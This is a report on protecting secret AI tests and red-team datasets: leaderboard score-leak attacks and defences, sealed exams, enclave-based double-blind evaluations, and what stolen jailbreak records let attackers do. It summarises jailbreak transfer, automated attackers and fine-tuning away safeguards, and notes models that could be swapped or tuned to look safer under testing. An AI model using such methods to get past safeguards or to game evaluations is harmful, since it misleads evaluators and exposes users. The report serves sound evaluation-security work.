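Even rounding to the nearest 5 points doesn't help much in the example. About 23 of the 200 random sheets would still receive a rounded score other than 50%, and a majority vote of those 23 would be right about 62% of the time. Rounding to the nearest 10 points would hide nearly all the random variation, but it would give the same score to models that got 66% and 74%.

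*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) measures the leak in bits, adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible replies to each submission. An exact score out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values, which is almost 10 bits. Two hundred such scores could carry up to about 2,000 bits, twice as many as the answer key contains. If the server reports only whether each submission beats the previous best, 200 submissions reveal at most 200 bits. Both figures are upper limits, and random answer sheets reveal much less.

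Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, works similarly. The server compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the server reports it in rounded form. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score. Even without a margin, only about six of 200 random answer sheets would set a new record on average, so the test taker would learn very little about the others.

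"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" analyses a leaderboard that reports a new best score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. It proves that after k submissions, scored on n test items, the error in the reported best score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), however the test taker chooses the submissions. If the leaderboard reports every score, a test taker can use those scores to produce an error of the order of √(k/n). Going from 200 to 20,000 submissions increases the first expression by about a quarter and the second tenfold.

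Blum and Hardt also devised a version that sets the margin automatically, and applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. It is weaker evidence of how well the method stops cheating, because that competition had little overfitting to begin with.

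*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) tests four defences against the same attack. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs when the server reported every score on the same items. It failed in all 20 runs with each defence: the Ladder, rounding, releasing only one score, and scoring on a fresh random subset each time.

The Ladder is weaker when a leaderboard reports several abilities separately, as many now do. A submission that isn't the best overall can still be the best for someone who cares more about mathematics than coding, so the server can reveal information more often. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested this on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of random "routers", programs that choose which of two models should answer each prompt, and combined them by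 majority vote.

When the server revealed only new records in the overall score, the final router ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the server revealed task scores for every router that no earlier one had dominated. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than most owners would allow. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development causes the same problem, but they cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting.

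*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on items for which the server has never reported a score. Kaggle does this by keeping part of the test for the final ranking, which can differ noticeably from the public one. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a contestant's best final score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored 0.844 in public. The contestant's best public submission, at 0.856, was among the worst in the final ranking. These gaps are small enough that luck may explain them. The final items lose some of their secrecy once the organisers publish scores on them, so they give the strongest protection only once.

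### Sealed exams

Two recent proposals combine several of these methods in an exam for AI models. Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype called PeerBench, in which many contributors supply tests continuously. Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad", an occasional event at which every model is given the same unseen tasks, but they have not yet run a pilot.

In the Olympiad, the organisers would invite the public to submit difficult tasks. A small committee would choose among them, check for duplicates and scoring loopholes, seal the tasks and publish a fingerprint. Developers would know the rules in advance, such as the time limits and answer format, but not what type of task to expect. Ideally, task authors would not enter models in the same round.

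PeerBench contributors commit to their tests with a hash, but they write the tests themselves, so they know the answers and could sell them. The platform relies on reputation scores to discourage this, and ideally on deposits that dishonest contributors would forfeit. At least three reviewers see random parts of each test in a form that is hard to copy, such as images. But PeerBench ranks reviewers by how closely their ratings match the consensus and lets them see one another's ratings, so a reviewer who finds a fault that others missed may rank higher by not reporting it.

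Under Cruz and Aji's proposal, developers would have to freeze their models before an Olympiad begins, so that they can't enter many versions and publish the best result. Cruz and Aji cite research that found companies had tested up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, before releasing one. PeerBench's prototype instead scores a new model immediately on the current tests, some of which the developer may have seen during an earlier model's run. Wohnig and colleagues also describe a stricter option in which registered models take a new test together on set dates.

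The organisers of the Olympiad would run every model with the same software, limits and settings. If they found a scoring error, they would announce it, correct it and rerun all the entries. A developer could hand over its model or let the organisers send questions to the model on the developer's own computers. In the second case, the organisers can't be sure that the developer keeps using the same model. They could ask some questions twice and look for inconsistent answers, but Cruz and Aji still recommend reporting results from developer-run models separately, as less reliable.

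Who runs the model also affects what a thief could gain. If the organisers already hold a frozen model, stealing the tasks can't improve its score. A company that runs the model itself could still use a stolen task, or read each question as it arrived. In both cases the tasks need the most protection before the model is frozen, while developers can still train on them.

After the exam, the Olympiad's organisers would publish the tasks and the scoring code. PeerBench publishes tests when it retires them. Outsiders can then look for errors, but later models may train on the tasks, so the next exam needs new ones. Cioppa and colleagues argue that a government agency choosing a supplier may be better off never releasing its test, even though nobody else can then verify the result. They suggest running a public competition and a private test side by side, though the owner would have to pay for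 two sets of items.

### Checking a test that outsiders can't read

The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check them for errors or bias. On the original version of the public benchmark GSM8k, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. Cruz and Aji report that after researchers removed faulty questions, Llama had eight times as many errors as Claude. Outsiders could not have discovered this if the questions had been private.

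Truong and colleagues argue that keeping a test's questions and answers secret is acceptable if its design is public. The SAT's owner keeps its current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST has long tested face recognition software on images that developers never see, and it publishes detailed results. Truong and colleagues cite Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards as a contrasting example, in which both the content and much of the design are private.

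A description of how a test was designed can reveal some kinds of bias, even to readers who haven't seen the questions. For example, Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. A new model that was no better than those five could score higher because nobody had removed the questions it could answer.

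Finding a wrong answer in the key usually requires access to the question. Nusrat's test is a partial exception, because the public programs contain the rules that produce the secret items. Someone who knew the shielding report well could have found the mistakes in those programs without seeing the test. The university group could publish its scoring rules too, but readers could not tell from them that one of the group's handwritten repairs was wrong.

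Wohnig and colleagues propose that a board with rotating members from several institutions oversee the exam and release questions after retiring them. The release helps researchers correct past results, but by then a developer may have released a model based on a faulty safety score. For tests that affect such decisions, it would be better to have independent experts check the questions and answers beforehand, even though each expert is another person who could leak the test.

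## Testing a secret model with a secret test

The payroll group can choose which experts check its questions before an exam. It has less control during the exam if the model runs on the developer's computers, because it has to send every question there. The group could avoid this by running the model itself, but it would need the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights can copy the model or run it without paying the developer, so developers guard them closely.

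Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

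P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In the payroll test, the group needs the developer's secret weights if it wants to run the model itself. The developer doesn't need to know the group's questions for its model to be tested on them, but it may want to check that the group is keeping to the agreed rules, especially if the group is using a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The easiest way to check is to read the prompts, which contain the secret questions.

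### Promises not to keep the questions

Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's interface and rely on the developer's promise not to log or train on them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of an alternative, that such promises and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Bucknall and colleagues are less confident. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but it is unclear whether outside evaluators get it, or whether anyone could verify that a developer was complying.

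Evaluators who use an ordinary account may not even have a promise that the developer won't train on their test data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers that had tested OpenAI's models. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by using a service whose terms allowed training on conversations. This exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks, though the survey doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them.

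The ARC puzzle benchmark has two secret test sets for this reason. Its organisers use the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and accept that it may leak. They did not run OpenAI's o3 on the fully private set.

The evaluator also has to trust that the model answering the questions is the one that customers will get. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine's controls behaved. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the model throughout.

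Receiving the model's weights would solve these problems for the evaluator, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

A neutral organisation could hold both the model and the test, as in the NIST programme launched in July 2026. According to its road map (NIST (2026)), the programme began with three tests and results from a single model. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST lists the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and video, and promises to protect submitted data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified. This arrangement needs no new technology, but both sides have to trust the host, and a host with many secret tests and models would be an attractive target.

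### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave is meant to reduce how much anyone has to trust the host. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let outsiders check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud company that inspected its own computer's memory would therefore find only encrypted data.

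Even with encryption, the program in the enclave could send the questions to the developer, so both sides need to know which program is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes that layer's hash, the same kind of fingerprint that the owner of a secret test can publish as a commitment. The chip then signs the list of hashes, and this signed statement is called an attestation.

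Trask and colleagues describe how a user should check the enclave's report. The user sends a new random number, which the enclave includes in the report so that nobody can pass off an old report as current. The user then checks the signature and compares the hashes in the report with those of the software both sides agreed to run. If the software's source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can work out the correct hashes for themselves. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, so the user can encrypt data that only that enclave can read.

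The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed source, so users have to trust the manufacturer about them. If someone extracts the chip's secret numbers or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, the attestation is no longer reliable.

### The Double Blind Evals protocol

An enclave can protect one customer from a cloud company, but in an evaluation, the model's developer and the evaluator want to hide things from each other. Both could read the program before sending it their data, but the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for scoring it may each contain trade secrets.

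Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A separate program checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding arrays of numbers, that can't send data over a network. Each side can then see that the other's hidden code can't send data out, without learning how that code works.

The payroll group and a developer would use the protocol as follows:

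1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The group prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents an enclave with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs large models. The only special power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Both ask the enclave for an attestation and check it.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or test. The developer's mock might accept a prompt and return meaningless text, which would let the group test its code without access to the real model.
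5. Both send their real files to the enclave over encrypted connections.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves or rejects it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it. It is then shut down.

In the basic design, only summary figures leave the enclave, and they go to the evaluator. The evaluator's questions and the model's replies would disappear with the enclave's memory. This protects the transcripts, but the evaluator would have trouble finding out why a model failed or whether it had cheated.

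### Two tests of a Gemini model

Google DeepMind announced the first two tests in August 2026. Both were of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model that Google sells but does not let customers download. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, ran one test with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other with private prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

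The AVERI test ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, not the test. They don't report the model's scores, the number of prompts or what the test cost. The pilot shows that several organisations could complete such a test, but gives no evidence about whether secrecy changed the model's score.

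AVERI received the model's replies, not just summary figures, and its staff decrypted and graded them. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies, and that neither evaluator could see the model's weights.

This secrecy depended on Google more than it is meant to under the protocol. The engineers could not rebuild Gemini's software entirely from public components in the time available, so some of its code was not open to inspection or limited to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

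Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is secure if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer have too little reason to collude against the user. In these tests, the cloud company was Google, which was also the developer that was not supposed to see the questions. The arrangement still protected AVERI against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log and later in training data, but it protected less well against deliberate cheating by Google. Everyone who wrote the paper works for an organisation that took part, so its account of the security is not an independent audit.

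### Earlier tests and what they cost

OpenMined tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes running GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial put no secrets at risk, and the evaluator could see the model's whole architecture. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and writing the evaluation and getting it approved took the rest. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing time.

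Rajore and colleagues measured the computation required more directly by running the same model, Llama2-7B, on an ordinary computer run by a trusted third party, in a GPU enclave, and with multi-party computation. In multi-party computation, the developer and evaluator each use their own computer and exchange random-looking messages to compute the result without either seeing the other's data. The totals below are estimates for a test of 5,153 samples, based on timing ten samples of 100 tokens each.

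| Method | Time per sample | Time for the whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1% to the running time, which is consistent with Nvidia's figure. Multi-party computation took about 230 times as long. It also required both sides to know the model's architecture, and its security depended on both running the agreed program faithfully.

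Enclaves without a GPU are much more expensive. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave that used only ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU: using ordinary processors raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubled it again.

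The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, and the compression was partly responsible for the gap. An evaluator who tests a compressed model may underestimate what the full one can do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when the test measures hacking ability.

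The enclave publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Unlike a score alone, this record lets a customer's enclave later check that it is running the same model, which would expose a developer that submitted one model for testing and sold another.

Medical researchers have a similar problem, because hospitals can't freely share patient data and companies don't want to hand over their models. MLCommons built a platform called MedPerf that tests models at the hospital, so the data never leaves, but this puts the company's model on someone else's computer. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that MedPerf can now run on Google's confidential computing service, which is intended to hide both the patient data and the model's code.

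### Computing on encrypted questions

With fully homomorphic encryption, the payroll group could encrypt its questions and send them to the developer, which would run the model on them without decrypting them. The replies would also be encrypted, and only the group could read them. The weights would stay with the developer, and the group wouldn't have to trust a chip manufacturer to keep its questions secret.

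The computation is extremely demanding. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a single H100 with an input of 128 tokens. That is roughly 100 English words, so most of the payroll group's faulty programs would be too long. *Cerium* (2025) used the same model and input length and measured only the time to the first token of the reply. Its token limit ruled out standard language-model benchmarks, so the researchers checked their system with multiple-choice questions instead.

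Homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove which model the developer ran, so an evaluator worried about a swapped model would need separate proof. For now, enclaves are the only one of these technologies that could plausibly run a long test on a large model.

### What an enclave leaves exposed

Scores can leak information even if the questions never leave the enclave. A developer could repeat the answer-sheet attack on a scoring server by submitting models that turn each question's text into an arbitrary answer, then combining the models according to their scores. The group can prevent this by limiting the number of runs and withholding the scores from the developer until the end.

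Side channels are indirect clues such as timing or the amount of data sent. Someone who can't read a reply may still be able to estimate its length from how long the model takes to produce it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that large groups of GPUs could leak more, because outsiders might learn about a model from the timing of messages between the chips.

Researchers have also found flaws in the enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that use side channels, interfere with a running enclave or exploit how its memory is addressed. They suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a result harder to fake but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the test. If each of three systems had an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance of a leak would rise from 5% to about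 14%.

A test that needs the internet doesn't fit this design. An agent taking BrowseComp has to search for the subject of each question, so its search terms would reveal much of the test to outsiders. The payroll test fits better if the group can put all the software it needs inside the enclave. If a second language model marks the explanations, that model has to run inside the enclave too, or its developer will receive the questions.

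Human grading again requires trusting someone with the replies, because graders have to read them. Once AVERI had decrypted Gemini's replies, their secrecy depended on AVERI's staff and computers.

An enclave also can't hide what the public already knows about a test. If a benchmark's published description lists its hazards, a developer can write similar prompts and train its model to refuse them. The developer knows that the copy it sends to the enclave will be tested, and could make that copy more cautious. The substitution would be detected only if someone compared the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights that customers use.

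Hiding the test from the developer can also make the evaluation worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's comments on an early audit by the group that became METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known how they were testing the model. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but think evaluators could get much of the same benefit from better access and information. That seems right for questions about how to operate a model, which a developer can answer without seeing the test.

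### How far anyone has adopted it

Google DeepMind's two tests are the only completed double-blind evaluations of a commercial language model that OpenMined or Google has described. Both used a model small enough to run on one machine. Trask and colleagues say that evaluating the largest models will require groups of connected enclaves, which they have not yet tried.

The hardware already has other commercial uses. Google Cloud uses Intel's enclave technology and newer Nvidia GPUs to run part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple's customers. A company can set up such a service once and use it for millions of requests, whereas each new evaluation may need its own agreement and code review.

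Among official evaluators, the Singapore institute has used the method on a commercial model, and the British institute took part in the GPT-2 trial. The American centre, CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement is meant to inform voluntary standards and does not require developers to use enclaves.

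Ordinary outside testing is still much more limited. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators often had only days to test a model and could only send prompts and read the replies. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time may prefer to send its questions through the developer's interface and spend that time testing.

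Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia voluntarily pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues point out that under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can walk away if it dislikes an evaluator's conditions.

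## What attack datasets contain and what a thief could do with them

A stolen attack stays useful as long as some system is vulnerable to it, whereas a stolen answer key helps only with its own test, and the owner can make it useless by writing new questions. Red-team testers usually keep much more than the attacks, so what a thief gains also depends on which parts of their records were in the stolen file.

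### The layers of a red-team record

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) is a public attack dataset that includes some of its testers' thinking. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Scale AI produced it. Experienced testers used an ordinary chat window to try to get answers to 240 harmful requests taken from HarmBench, a public test set. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and couldn't see what the others had tried. Human reviewers and an AI judge then checked the successes. Testers also spent 240 hours trying to recover hazardous biology knowledge from a model that researchers had trained to forget it.

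The dataset contains 2,912 prompts in 537 successful conversations. The table lists the layers of a typical red-team record, roughly from least to most revealing, and shows what Scale AI made public from each.

| Layer | What a thief could learn | What is public for MHJ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | What the testers were worried about | The requests, minus many on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
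| Successful attack | Wording that got past a safeguard | The testers' messages |
| Model's reply | The harmful content itself | Nothing |
| Failed attempts | What the safeguards catch | Only the testers' mentions of other ideas they tried |
| Tester's reasoning | Why an attack took the form it did | A tactic label and a note on each conversation, plus comments on each defence |
| Success rates | Which system or safeguard is weakest | Rates for each defence |

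Which part of an attack dataset is most useful depends on the thief's goal. Someone who wants to make a weapon would learn most from the models' replies, while someone who wants to keep attacking AI systems would probably prefer the testers' notes.

Successful attacks took the testers about 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. At 15 minutes each, the 537 conversations represent more than 130 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts.

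Most attempts in a full record are failures. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, about 97% of attempts did not produce a confirmed success. An attacker can still learn from failures. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, an attacking program that keeps a library of strategies. When a strategy keeps failing, PIMiner narrows the description of where it works and records the conditions in which it fails, so the library can improve even after a run with no successes.

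### Reuse against unpatched systems

The simplest misuse is to send a stolen attack to a system whose owner hasn't blocked it. A company that hosts its own model can add a new filter for every customer at once, but it can't update copies of a downloadable model that other people run.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how known attacks affected eight downloadable models. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, first as plain text and then using attacks from published research, practitioners and online communities. Across the eleven attacks they analysed, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

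The three smaller models accounted for most of this rise, with an average increase of about 21 percentage points. The average for the five larger models hardly changed if each model counts equally. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, perhaps because they recognised the attack or failed to understand the altered request. An untargeted collection of known attacks may therefore be little use against some models.

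Developers can block attacks they have seen, so the research organisation FAR.AI expects exact copies of public prompts to work less well (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). FAR.AI therefore takes techniques from public attacks and writes new versions for its tests.

FAR.AI also compared two versions of the Grok model. Ten of its expert-designed attacks reliably produced answers to biology requests from Grok 4.3, but none did so with Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects tested, Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to a similar or larger number of attacks. An update can apparently block attacks in one subject and leave others vulnerable, but a comparison of two versions can't show how long a typical stolen attack would keep working.

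### Transfer to other models

A thief can also try stolen attacks on models that the testers never attacked. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition with 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that were not in the competition. One try made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten tries were enough in nearly every scenario for most models.

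Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were the most likely to work elsewhere. Li, Li and Shao (2026) found the same pattern in *TreeTeaming*, which covers models that accept both text and images. Attacks developed against GPT-4o succeeded on about 98% of 500 harmful questions when replayed on two weaker models. Attacks developed against those two models succeeded on only 18.8% and 29.4% of the questions when replayed on GPT-4o.

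In the payroll exercise, the company's own assistant was harder to attack than a competitor's. The few attacks that worked on the company's assistant would probably be more useful to a thief targeting other products than those that worked on the competitor's.

Programs that learn to choose attacks can also work against models they weren't trained on. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two that were trained against Llama-3 and then attacked Mistral without further training. Their success rates were 86% and 98% of those in same-model tests.

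Competition data may exaggerate how well attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families, but participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be due to participants revising their attacks.

Researchers have already reused MHJ in this way. *M2S* reports that they converted its conversations into single prompts, which succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model. The converted prompts sometimes outperformed the original conversations, by up to 17.5 percentage points. Finished attacks can evidently be adapted without access to the models' replies.

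### Training or prompting an automated attacker

A thief can train a language model on a stolen collection so that it learns to write attacks. Li and colleagues say that legitimate testers could use MHJ this way, and a criminal could do the same with a similar file.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained such an attacker in *Jailbreak-R1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 attack examples with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. A second version had the same training without the examples. The version trained on the examples was more successful against seven of eight target models, and its average success rate across all eight was about 9 percentage points higher.

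An attacker can also turn a collection of techniques into a much larger number of prompts. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combined 912 publicly available strategies with 125 harmful requests to make 114,000 prompts. They then trained models on the higher-scoring prompts to write new attacks from a plain request. A thief could expand a stolen list of techniques in the same way, although this example shows how much raw material is available without theft.

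An attacker can sometimes skip training and put stolen notes into a model's prompt instead. Wang and colleagues gave PIMiner's library to several other attacking models and tested them against GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, successes rose from 3 to 11 (14% to 52%), though the test had only 21 items.

Other studies suggest that written strategies keep working in new settings. *ASTRA* (2025) reports that a fixed library of strategies remained effective when different attacking models used it and when the harmful requests came from a new dataset. In *Genesis* (2025), strategies learned against one model nearly always remained effective against web agents running on another, and they worked much better than attacks that started without a library.

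Stealing such a library may not save a thief much money. Wang and colleagues estimate that building theirs cost about $20 in queries to the target models, assuming the user already had a subscription for the attacking model. A stolen library would be worth more if the testers had built it using access that outsiders can't buy, such as access to an unreleased model.

### Learning what a defender does not test

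A thief can look for kinds of attacks that are missing from a stolen dataset. If every recorded attack on an AI payroll assistant arrived by email, the thief might guess that nobody had tested attacks through its calendar. The guess could be wrong, because the stolen file may be incomplete or another team may have run those tests.

The MHJ experiments show why gaps like this can matter. Developers had mostly tested their defences with automated, single-message attacks. Li and colleagues compared the human testers with six automated attacks on three openly available defences. The humans' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the automated attacks' combined rate, even though a request counted towards that rate if any of the six attacks succeeded.

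The humans also had other advantages, so using several messages doesn't explain the whole difference. They had also learned about the gap from published research, so the experiment doesn't measure what a thief would gain from a private record. Published test descriptions already reveal many gaps. For example, Maple and colleagues state that their benchmark excludes multi-turn conversations, images and agents that use tools.

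### Reading hazardous content in the replies

A harmful reply, such as a chatbot's explanation of how to make a poison, stays useful to a thief even after the developer blocks the attack that produced it. To a thief who wants to use that information, the content of the replies matters more than how the testers got them.

The scoring material can also be hazardous. For each of its 360 harmful requests, FAR.AI collected answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek model and turned their key points into a rubric. The rubric lists information expected in a harmful answer, so a thief could learn from it even without the test transcripts.

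Some of that information may be wrong. The people who checked the AI judges' decisions for FAR.AI were not subject experts, and on technical requests they assessed whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct. Neither Timm and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how much the replies would help someone carry out a real-world attack.

### Removing an open model's safeguards

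Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it, or train it further, on chosen examples. If the examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers, the model may stop refusing such requests. A red-team record that contains both requests and replies provides such pairs. The public MHJ dataset doesn't, because Scale AI removed the replies.

Li and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish on using fine-tuning to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 model. Guo and colleagues also weakened models, to give their automated attacker easier targets during training. They used harmful data to produce three progressively less safe versions, but they had generated it from a public set of requests.

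FAR.AI likewise used a jailbroken downloadable model to write most of its harmful requests. Anyone who can do this can probably make training examples without stealing them. Stolen replies might still be better examples if they came from a more capable model, particularly one tested with its safeguards off. None of these studies compared stolen or private red-team data with public data for this purpose.

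### A leak that enters later training data

A thief who posts a red-team file online may affect models that nobody intended to attack. Developers collect training text from the web, so they could train on the file without noticing. A model might then become better at writing attacks or repeat hazardous information from the replies in the file.

A model trained on leaked attacks might also learn to refuse them while remaining vulnerable to slightly different ones. Testing it on those attacks would then make it look safer than it was, as with memorised refusals. Maple and colleagues keep their exact attacks secret partly to prevent this. They also warn that a model trained to recognise the form of an attack may reject harmless messages that look similar.

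The size of these effects is uncertain. In the earlier experiments with tiny models, ten or fewer copies of the MATH test made little difference to scores, so one leaked file might have no noticeable effect unless other sites copied it. But those experiments measured recall of mathematics solutions, and the result may not apply to attacks or to much larger models.

### What reasoning adds to finished attacks

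A finished attack shows what worked once. If the defender blocks it, a thief who has only the attack's text must guess which part triggered the block and what to change. A tester's notes may explain why the attack worked, which alternatives failed and which details didn't matter. A thief with those notes might need fewer attempts to write a replacement.

The *TreeTeaming* study comes closest to testing this. Li, Li and Shao took finished attacks and written strategies from two weaker models and tried them on GPT-4o. They either replayed the attacks unchanged or gave the strategies to a program that used them to make new attacks.

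| Model the material came from | Success on GPT-4o with finished attacks | Success on GPT-4o with strategies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 18.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.4% | 82.8% |

The difference is large, but the comparison is unfair because the program with the strategies could revise an attack up to five times in response to GPT-4o's replies, while the finished attacks could not change. The strategies also had no advantage when transferred from GPT-4o to the weaker models, where finished attacks already worked about 98% of the time.

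FAR.AI's experiment gives a better idea of how useful it is to know attack techniques. FAR.AI built attacks from 67 known components. A computer combined the components at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose combinations for another 500. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal attacks among 500 expert combinations |
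|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert and the random search had the same building blocks, so the expert's advantage came from knowing which ones to use. Good notes could pass on that kind of knowledge, although the experiment tested a person's experience and not a written record. The expert mostly did better on the same weak points that random search had found, and did not uncover a different kind of weakness. The expert's combinations had a higher average success rate on every model, but none was universal on the two most resistant models.

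Experiments with written guidance suggest the same conclusion but don't isolate the effect of reasoning. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) compared attacking agents given no guidance, general human advice, or a guide developed from earlier attacks. The agent with the guide had the highest success rate in every setting and used the fewest attack tools per case. PIMiner's library also helped other attackers, but its files contain example attacks as well as strategies and known failures, and Wang and colleagues did not test the examples alone.

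Whether reasoning helps may depend on how an attacker uses it. Guo and colleagues found that telling a model to reason before writing an attack did not improve its results, but reasoning did help after they trained the model on examples that included it. They generated that reasoning from existing attacks, so it may differ from notes a tester made while working.

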